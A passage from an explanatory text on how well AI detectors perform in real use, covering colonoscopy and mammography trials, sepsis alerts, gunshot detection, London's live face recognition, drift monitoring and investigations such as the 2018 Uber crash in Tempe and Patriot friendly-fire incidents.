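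Even a detector that helps endoscopists while they use it could make them perform worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres in a 2025 study described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists in the three months before and the three months after a detector was introduced. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

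The study can't establish that the endoscopists lost skill. The season or the mix of patients may have changed, and adjusting for recorded differences doesn't account for unrecorded ones. The detector could itself have changed the mix if endoscopists tended to switch it on for patients who were likely to have polyps, because the remaining patients would then have had fewer polyps.

Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss among experienced endoscopists, who detected polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the detector and 27.2% after its removal. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss is still possible. Detection rates rose for three individual endoscopists and fell for three. The novices' gain largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between patients, so they had learned little from the detector that they could use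 without it. Their result is less certain because some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase (one did only 14).

The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish endoscopists were still using the detector for other patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the detector is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter to a hospital whose detector breaks down for an afternoon, because its endoscopists would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

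### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

Colonoscopy studies mostly count polyps, and the detectors' effect on cancer deaths is still unknown. Mammography researchers can get closer to measuring that effect by counting interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening is due.

There is good reason for trials to measure more than the number of cancers found. An earlier generation of mammography software looked promising in reader studies but disappointed in practice. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes one study of what happened after clinics adopted it. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, though chance could explain the rise. Detection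 of invasive cancers did not rise. The software also increased false alarms and costs, and its use in screening proved hard to justify.

Lång and colleagues ran MASAI, a randomised trial of a newer detector, Transpara, in southwest Sweden. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the others. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Transpara therefore took the place of the second radiologist for 92% of the women in its group.

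Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that in the full trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

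Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less work, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, is just within that margin. The trial is good evidence that the reduction in reading did little or no harm by this measure, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

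Gommers and colleagues also report that the hit rate rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, counting interval cancers as misses. This figure can rise even if screening prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 as the control group, its hit rate would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The expert panel is reassured that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should show whether finding these cancers early leaves fewer to find.

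MASAI also put the two-cutoff strategy from signal detection theory into practice. Radiologists saw the risk score before they decided, and Lång and colleagues hoped this would make them more willing to recall women with high scores and less willing to recall women with low ones. Screening found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10 and about one in 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. If a radiologist's own evidence were independent of the score, and her d′ were 2, her best cutoff would be about three standard deviations higher for women with scores of 1 to 7 than for women with a score of 10.

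The researchers told the radiologists to recall the women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The radiologists recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer.

### Routine mammography screening in Germany

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a detector under looser conditions, with radiologists choosing for each mammogram whether to use a viewer with AI. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software, made by Vara, tagged clearly unsuspicious mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram to be normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist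 to look again.

The radiologists could choose which viewer to use. Some used the AI viewer to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not zoom into all four images at once. This moved cancers into the control group, so Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and weight the data to give the groups a similar mix of AI tags and of radiologists.

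| Measure | With AI, raw | Control, raw | With AI, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment more than doubles the relative gain in cancers found, from 8% to 17.6%, and turns a 16% increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The reasons for adjusting are convincing, but the favourable result on recalls depends entirely on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method on an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect, and got a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. The check showed no sign of bias, but it could have missed a fairly large bias. The gain in detection is more believable because MASAI, a randomised trial, found a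 similar gain.

The extra cancers found included about 0.6 in situ cancers and 0.4 invasive cancers per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues left the effect on interval cancers to a follow-up of two to three years, so PRAIM provides stronger evidence about detection than about benefit to patients.

The alerts were rare and fairly reliable. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them among about 261,000 women and changed their decision after 1,077. Those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, so at least one alert in 11 correctly indicated cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also correct.

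It is unclear whether anybody needs to read the mammograms tagged normal. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among about 155,000 of them (0.13 per 1,000), compared with 25 among about 107,000 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made radiologists less thorough, although they didn't recall fewer of these women and the numbers are small. If it did, a screening programme that left those 155,000 mammograms unread would miss more than 20 cancers.

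### Thresholds, monitoring and workflow in mammography

Both projects allow a direct comparison of the detector's performance in use with what its developers expected. Vara set its thresholds on older mammograms representative of German screening, aiming to tag 60% as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In PRAIM, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. The match is impressive because the sites used mammography machines from five manufacturers, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over 12 sites.

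Transpara's general calibration fitted the Swedish population less well. It should have put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but 21% scored 1 and 7% scored 10. The researchers instead used local scores to set the cutoff for the highest-risk group, aiming to include 1% of mammograms, and the group included 1.2%. The mismatch at the top score appeared to do little harm, since mammograms that scored 10 still accounted for 85% of the cancers found at screening, close to the 87% to 90% in earlier retrospective studies.

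During the trial, the Swedish team also compared the recall rate with the 2.1% recorded in the six months before it began, because a drop could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. They could have stopped the trial after 80,000 women if the cancer detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000. In Germany, Vara monitored the software's predictions live, and radiologists had training before using them.

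The workflows had less in common. MASAI removed most second readings and showed radiologists the risk score from the start, while PRAIM kept both readers and held back its alerts until a radiologist had reached a decision. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another workflow, from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the detector acted as a third reader. Radiologists did not see its results, and any mammogram above a set score went to a consensus conference. All three studies reported more cancers found, so success doesn't seem to depend on one workflow. Limiting what the detector shows radiologists may matter more. MASAI showed marks on only about 30% of mammograms, to avoid distracting radiologists and increasing false alarms.

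### Retinopathy screening and unusable images

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* notes that detectors for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can catch over 90% of cases and correctly clear over 90% of healthy patients. It adds that Thailand would want them because it has 1,500 ophthalmologists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and half of those ophthalmologists work in Bangkok.

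Problems with lighting, image quality and internet connections disrupted the use of Google's screening system in Thai clinics. These aren't detection errors in the usual sense, and a retest on stored photographs can miss all three because it starts with images that someone has already managed to take and upload.

Poor images are common outside specialist clinics. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in usable images when field workers use handheld cameras and don't dilate the patient's pupils. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom need referral, using a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If every photograph is usable, the clinic refers 180 people, including 90 of the 100 who need it.

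Now suppose that a fifth of the patients, equally ill on average, have unusable photographs, and that the detector's error rates on the rest are unchanged. If the clinic sends the patients with unusable photographs home, it finds only 72 of the 100. If it refers them all, it finds 92, but referrals rise from 180 to 344. Most Thais with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work, so an unnecessary referral can mean a long journey for the patient.

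Images that the software could not process were much easier to handle in MASAI. Transpara failed to process 306 mammograms, under 1% of its group, and two radiologists read those in the usual way. A Thai clinic without an ophthalmologist has no specialist on site to read the images its system can't process.

### A trial is also a test condition

A trial can show whether a detector's alarm is correct, which retests on old records usually can't. If a detector flags an old mammogram that both radiologists passed as normal, nobody did a biopsy at the time, so the alarm may be false or the radiologists may have missed a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues point out that a prospective study can follow up the alarm and find out. A trial also measures how the whole team performs, including radiologists who reject correct alerts and endoscopists who are tired of the detector's boxes. With random assignment,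 researchers can attribute a difference in results to the detector without the elaborate corrections that PRAIM needed.

But the people who run a trial choose its conditions. Sixteen radiologists at one centre read all the MASAI mammograms, and all the images came from one model of machine. Most were experienced, and only those with more than two years of experience could read alone. Because MASAI's readings came from only one centre, its results can't be used to calculate a prediction interval for another centre. PRAIM's 12 sites are better for that purpose, although its main results are averages across them. Maas and colleagues excluded colonoscopy patients whose bowels were not clean enough, although ordinary clinics still have to deal with such patients.

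Staff also pay attention differently during a trial, because they know that researchers have trained them and are checking the results. Eisemann and colleagues note that their radiologists were still learning to use the software, so later results could be better or worse. Lång and colleagues warn that proof of safety could itself encourage radiologists to rely on AI too much over time. A trial can't measure this effect if it ends before the effect appears.

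The detector may also change after a trial. MASAI tested Transpara version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on the same kind of Norwegian screening data. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but both versions gave it to roughly 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that buys version 2.1 may get a better detector, but MASAI's interval cancer results from Sweden are for version 1.7.

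## Records from detectors in routine use

A detector in routine use produces records for as long as it is switched on, whereas a trial ends after a year or two. These records cover ordinary operators doing their normal work, and they soon include far more cases than any trial. However, most are kept to manage the work or satisfy a regulator, and they rarely contain the information needed to calculate a hit rate.

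### What an alarm log leaves out

Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms and staff confirm that 20 were real. If the other 80 were false, the positive predictive value is 20%. The hit rate also depends on how many targets raised no alarm. If the detector missed one target, it found 20 of 21, or 95%. If it missed 30, it found 20 of 50, or 40%. The log is the same in both cases because staff check only the alarms, a problem known as incomplete verification.

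The response to an alarm can also change the outcome. If a nurse gives antibiotics after an alert and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert may be logged as a false alarm even though it was correct.

A third difficulty is that "confirmed" has no fixed meaning. It can mean that a patient later met a set of clinical criteria, that police found a bullet casing, or that the person an officer stopped was the one in the photograph.

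Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often treat records of this kind as if they were designed to compare systems. Their example is automated driving. California required companies to report each time a test car's automation disengaged, along with the miles driven. A company that tests on empty suburban roads will report fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, even if its cars are worse. National crash reports count crashes without the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes.

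The paper offers an argument and practical advice but no new measurements. Lin and colleagues advise evaluators to decide what they want to claim before they look at the data. They advise developers to record exposure (miles, patients, faces) from the first day, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. They also point out that the company running a system usually has the best data about it and the most to gain from a good result.

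### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

According to Halamka and Cerrato, in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. An outside validation in 2021 was much less favourable, with a hit rate of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% for admitted patients, as cited by Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. One likely reason for the gap is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects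 an infection, so an alert based on the order can look accurate in a test without giving the doctor any new information.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits. For each health system, they found the threshold that gave a 60% hit rate. The table treats each score above that threshold as an alert and gives the number of alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

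| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for a 60% hit rate | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per correct alert | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Only one of the four AUCs lies within Epic's range, and two are above it. This doesn't prove bad faith or even bad estimation, because the range of a few earlier results is a poor guide to the result at a new site, as in the five-hospital example. With only three earlier sites, the result at even a randomly chosen new site would fall outside their range half the time.

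The thresholds are more troubling for a hospital that hopes to copy its neighbour's settings. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of cases, and would have found fewer with a threshold of 37. These differences remained even though all four systems had tuned the model to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before the patient reaches hospital. Michigan and Oregon, which had the two lowest AUCs, contributed data only from large referral centres, where patients are more complicated and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

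The last row of the table concerns patients who developed sepsis in the first hour with no blood count available. The researchers left them out because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without a blood count. Counting them as misses lowers Michigan's hit rate from 60% to about 42%.

The revised model is still clearly better than the original, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems. In the cases it caught, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered a relevant test or antibiotics. But more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

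The number of alerts a clinician faces per case depends heavily on the counting method. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the revised model silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without local tuning. Counting each stay once, they found a hit rate of 62%, a positive predictive value of 14.5% and six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the model hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

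The count per stay makes the model look better than it is, because for a patient with sepsis it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alert. The count per hour is closer to what a nurse experiences, although hospitals usually mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have come at the right time.

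Sepsis records are especially useful because researchers can apply the same definition to every patient, including those who raised no alert. However, an alert can affect whether a patient meets the definition, because it may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for bacteria), both of which the definition requires. Wong and colleagues found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. The silent run in Boston, where alerts could not influence anyone, also gave a positive predictive value within the range Wong and colleagues found. Neither study can count patients whose sepsis was never treated.

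### Gunshot detection

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones on buildings and street furniture to detect gunfire and send police to the spot. New York has more than 2,000 of these sensors. The company has advertised a "proven detection system" that is "faster and more accurate". The city's chief auditor disagreed in *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System Overwhelmingly Sends Officers to Locations* (2024), a statement that only 13% of alerts had led to a confirmed shooting. The share was still only 20% in the best month the auditors examined, Smart Cities Dive reported.

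An unconfirmed alert may still have been a real shooting, so the audit doesn't support CBS News's report that the system gave false alarms 87% of the time. According to Newsday, the police department replied that a shooting counts as confirmed only if officers find casings, a firearm, damage, video, witnesses, victims or other evidence. A revolver leaves no casings behind, and someone who fires into the air from a car may leave no evidence at all. SoundThinking called the audit "gravely misinformed".

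Two honest accuracy figures for the same alerts can differ widely. In an invented example, police receive 1,000 alerts, find evidence of gunfire at 130, and report 30 to the company as mistakes. If every alert counts as correct unless police report it as a mistake, accuracy is 97%. If an alert counts as correct only when police find evidence, accuracy is 13%. The calculations differ in how they count the other 840 alerts, and neither shows how many of those were gunfire.

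The missing quantity is how often officers find evidence when a shooting really happened:

positive predictive value = share of alerts confirmed / share of real shootings at which officers find evidence

If officers find evidence at half of real shootings, and 13% of alerts are confirmed, then 26% of alerts are real. If they find it at a quarter, 52% are real. For the 97% figure to be right, they would have to find evidence at fewer than one real shooting in seven. A police force could estimate how often officers find evidence fairly cheaply, by checking how often they found other evidence at shootings recorded by security cameras. It could also estimate the hit rate for shootings known from emergency calls and hospitals by checking how many had raised an alert, though these would probably be the more serious shootings.

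The contract may have contributed to the number of alerts. *Audit Glance NYPD Shotspotter* (2024), the auditors' one-page summary, attributes the over-reporting of loud noises to the police department's performance standards. If standards penalise a company for missing gunfire but not for reporting a backfire, the company has an incentive to lower its threshold. The sensors are also in neighbourhoods with many shootings, so the same equipment would have a lower positive predictive value in a district with fewer.

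The police department rejects confirmed shootings as a measure and argues that the alerts bring officers to the scene faster and give a more accurate location than emergency calls do. This standard is reasonable and can be tested, but *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* notes that the department hadn't compared how quickly it responded to alerts and to emergency calls about shots fired outdoors. The auditors made the comparison and concluded that the department substantially overstated the time saved. They also estimated the officer time spent on unconfirmed alerts, which in their example came to almost 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer attended each alert and twice that if two did.

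The auditors advised the city not to renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) reports that the city's comptroller refused on procurement grounds to register the renewal, so his refusal does not settle how accurate the system is.

### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) parks vans with cameras on busy streets and compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people it wants to find. The Met publishes figures for every deployment in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Between 6 January and 16 October, 295 deployments scanned about 4.6 million faces and produced about 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. Officers confirmed that 17 of the alerts were false.

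On these figures, about 99% of alerts were correct, a far higher share than in the other two systems. The Met prefers to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives about 0.0004%. That rate would be low for almost any system, because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the list. Even if all 2,880 alerts had been false, it would have been only 0.06%. The share of alerts that are false is much more informative for officers and the people they stop. South East Londoner reports that this share fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, although the 2020 figure is exactly seven in eight and may be based on very few alerts.

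The log's column for unconfirmed true alerts contains about 50, and its column for unconfirmed false alerts contains none. Apparently, the force counted an alert as true whenever officers couldn't establish who the person was. If all 50 were false, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%, which is still low. The log also has clerical errors, such as seven alerts in Bromley on 29 September that appear in none of the four columns, though four of them led to arrests.

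A correct alert is not necessarily useful. More than a third of all alerts ended in no action. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes a man whom officers stopped and questioned briefly. They let him go because the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions and there was no warrant for his arrest.

The log does not record misses. If the cameras recognised 90% of the listed people who walked past, they missed about 320, and if they recognised half, they missed about 2,860. The published figures give no reason to prefer either estimate. A controlled test can measure misses, because testers can put volunteers on a watchlist and know how many faces the software should find. The Met and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test their software for a study published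 in 2023. The Met cites that study as showing no statistically significant bias between ethnic groups, but Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* mentions that others dispute this reading.

The same argument has arisen over alerts on the street. In the year to September 2025 the Met counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force as calling the imbalance not statistically significant. That depends on the share of scanned faces that belonged to Black people. If the share was 40% and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 1% of the time. The probability passes 5% only if the share was at least about half. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, so ten cases can't show what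 caused the imbalance, but they are more informative than the force implies.

Watchlist size has a direct effect on false alerts, because the software compares every face with every photograph:

expected false alerts = faces scanned × photographs on the watchlist × false matches per comparison

The Met's lists held about 15,000 to 19,000 people this year, so the 17 false alerts came from roughly 80 billion comparisons, or about one in five billion. With a list ten times as long and the same threshold, the same crowds would produce about 170 false alerts. Correct alerts would increase only if the added people also walked past. Differences in list length also make it hard to compare police forces. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows lists of about 2,700 to 9,400 people, which should produce fewer false alerts per face even if the software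 is no better.

The threshold was 0.64 at every London deployment. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts but let more wanted people pass unrecognised, and the log would show only the drop in false alerts. The only visible sign of the missed people would be fewer arrests, which could equally mean that fewer wanted people were present. The force also makes matching easier by building its list mainly from custody photographs and excluding security camera images, which it considers too poor. Its results therefore don't apply to searches that start from such images.

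Officers also check the system's alerts. An alert goes first to an officer in the van, and colleagues on the street then approach the person. The Met says that no false alert has led to an arrest, but in 2024, after a false alert, officers held Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. The experiments with face-match reviewers suggest that the few false matches left at a strict threshold are the hardest for people to reject. Training might help, but Britain's data-protection regulator found that the Met was not refreshing its officers' training in live face recognition or officially recording who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

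### Monitoring for drift

A detector's performance can decline over time. Halamka and Cerrato describe an experiment by the news site STAT and MIT with a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010. Its AUC started at 0.73 and fell below 0.60 by the end of 2015. They attribute the decline to a change in the hospital's diagnosis codes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first signs of decline appeared before the codes changed in 2015. They also quote a proposal to retrain such models on a schedule, for example every eight months. Scheduled retraining suits gradual decline but does little when a hospital suddenly switches its codes.

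Most monitoring relies on figures that can be collected without a diagnosis, such as the number of alarms, the spread of scores and the rate at which operators override the detector. As the tumour example showed, counting alarms is a good way to detect a rise in false alarms. A department that screens 1,000 patients a week would expect about 31 alarms, and would notice within a week if the number rose to 98, as it would at the field rates.

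A fall in the hit rate is much harder to see. Suppose the detector suddenly finds half as many tumours as before, while false alarms stay the same. The weekly count drops from about 31 to 27, well within ordinary variation, and it would take about four months of data to be confident of the change. If the false-alarm rate also rose from 2.3% to 2.7%, the count would not change.

Even an obvious change can be hard to interpret. The Metropolitan Police has used its cameras on the High Road in Wood Green, north London, five times this year.

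| Date | Hours | Alerts | Faces scanned (estimate) | Alerts per 10,000 faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January | 5.9 | 14 | 21,660 | 6 |
| 18 March | 5.3 | 22 | 31,360 | 7 |
| 22 May | 6.3 | 19 | 31,385 | 6 |
| 24 July | 4.2 | 15 | 8,743 | 17 |
| 16 September | 4.8 | 15 | 4,324 | 35 |

Alerts per face rose more than fivefold between January and September, although the threshold stayed the same and the watchlist grew by only 9%. A monitoring program would flag this increase. But officers confirmed all 15 alerts in September as correct, and alerts per hour hardly changed after March. The cameras may have moved, or the force may have changed how it estimates the crowd. Someone who knows what happened on the day has to investigate, because statistics alone can't identify the cause.

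Overrides are ambiguous in a similar way. If nurses dismiss more sepsis alerts than they did last year, the alerts may have become worse, or the nurses may have grown more tired of them. If nurses dismiss fewer, the model may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking its alerts. Cases that an operator catches without an alarm are more informative, because each one is a confirmed miss by the detector. Counting these cases still understates how many the detector misses when the operator overlooks the same things.

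An organisation can measure the hit rate directly by planting known targets. An airport can send a dummy bomb through its scanner, and a police force can add volunteers to its watchlist and have them walk past the cameras. If the cameras recognise 45 of 50 volunteers, the hit rate is 90%, with a confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The exercise also tests the operators if they don't know which cases are planted. However, planted targets may be too easy to detect. A volunteer may walk past with an uncovered face, while someone on the real watchlist may see the police signs and pull down a cap.

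Random checks of unflagged cases avoid this problem because they use real targets, but in the tumour example 300 of them would find less than one missed tumour on average. The department would find more by concentrating on patients whose scores fell just short of the threshold. At the field rates, 16 of the 25 missed tumours are among the roughly 1,600 patients with scores between 1 and 2, so 300 checks in that band would find about three. Some checks still have to go to patients with lower scores, or the department would never discover a new type of tumour that the detector scores as perfectly healthy. The department then has to weight each result to account for how likely that patient was to be chosen.

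## Investigations of individual failures

Routine records show how many alarms a detector raised, but rarely why a particular decision went wrong. After a death or a public outcry, investigators can collect sensor data, video, phone records and interviews about the event and work out who knew what, and when. They have done this for a test car in Arizona, missile batteries in Iraq and school cameras in Maryland. Much less is known about a failed US Air Force target recogniser, but it is a clear example of what happens when conditions in the field differ from the training data.

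### A pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a main road in Tempe. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

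The system drove a mapped 11.2-mile loop by itself, and Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. Smart Cities Dive reported that Uber had not programmed the software to react to pedestrians outside crosswalks. Herzberg was about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. According to *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, the software restarted its tracking with each new label, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

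The system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than the system allowed, and it was designed not to brake in an emergency if braking would only soften the crash. *Blind Spot* explains that the developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. If so, the developers got rid of false alarms by accepting more misses, which they expected the driver to catch. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 22 mph instead of 39 if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to engage and then slowed it at 7 metres per second squared.

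The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at about 7 m/s² needs 59 metres to stop, so she had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before impact to stop in time. According to *Blind Spot*, the system alerted her about 0.2 seconds before impact, so even a very alert driver who waited for the alert could not have stopped in time. She had to watch the road as if she were driving, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

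Uber had also removed other safeguards. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one (Fortune, 2019). It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving, without fully replacing them. A camera recorded the driver, but managers rarely checked whether drivers were paying attention.

NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. But NTSB also calls long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. A company can plan for a typical effect, so ranking the driver's distraction above Uber's failures is open to question.

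Uber might have inferred from the road's layout and signs that people crossed there. The central strip had what looked like a brick path, along with four signs forbidding people to cross. A developer who relied on crash records would have seen no problem, because ten years of records for that stretch contained no pedestrian deaths or injuries. The city's pedestrian count is weaker evidence than the path and signs. It recorded 66 pedestrians in a day in June 2018 along about 500 feet of the road, which had no pavement, but a musical event nearby probably inflated the count, and it doesn't show how many people crossed.

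Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own claim about a case its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle situations they hadn't anticipated.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery uses radar to track objects in the air and fires interceptor missiles at those classified as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three crew members, according to Fox News. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance. The full report is classified, but in its public summary the board acknowledged that there was often too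 little data to determine the exact causes.

The operating procedure suited heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has no time to consider each target. It was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. But the batteries in Iraq engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. In the two fatal incidents, one aircraft was classified as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar.

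Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is a low error rate, one in 20,500. But two of the 11 engagements in the summary, nearly one in five, were mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft; the other nine were against missiles. Because 60 batteries were in the field, the board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even at one million observations, an error rate of one in 500,000 would produce two mistakes on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that would take about 1.5 million independent observations without an error.

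The crews had little information to check the software against. Mode IV, which identifies friendly aircraft by radio, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Crews also received little information from other radars, and some had only a weak connection to their own battalion headquarters. The summary does not reconstruct what either crew saw before firing, so it is unclear whether they had a realistic chance to stop.

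The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That makes sense when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles, but more control helps a crew little if it has no better evidence than the software. Human oversight also takes time, and the system was automated because time is short in a heavy attack. People make the same kind of mistake as the software. In the third incident, the Americans who attacked the Patriot battery believed it was an enemy one. The board also proposed repairing Mode IV and giving returning aircraft safe corridors, which would reduce errors by both software and people.

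The Patriots did very well against missiles, their assigned task, so a test limited to missiles would not have revealed the problem. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In August 2023, Baltimore County's school board approved a $2.66 million contract with Omnilert, which sells software that searches security-camera images for guns. According to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023), no other company bid, and Omnilert's spokesperson said the product had not yet been proven against an active shooter on a live campus. The district had tried a weapon-detection system at a few schools that spring.

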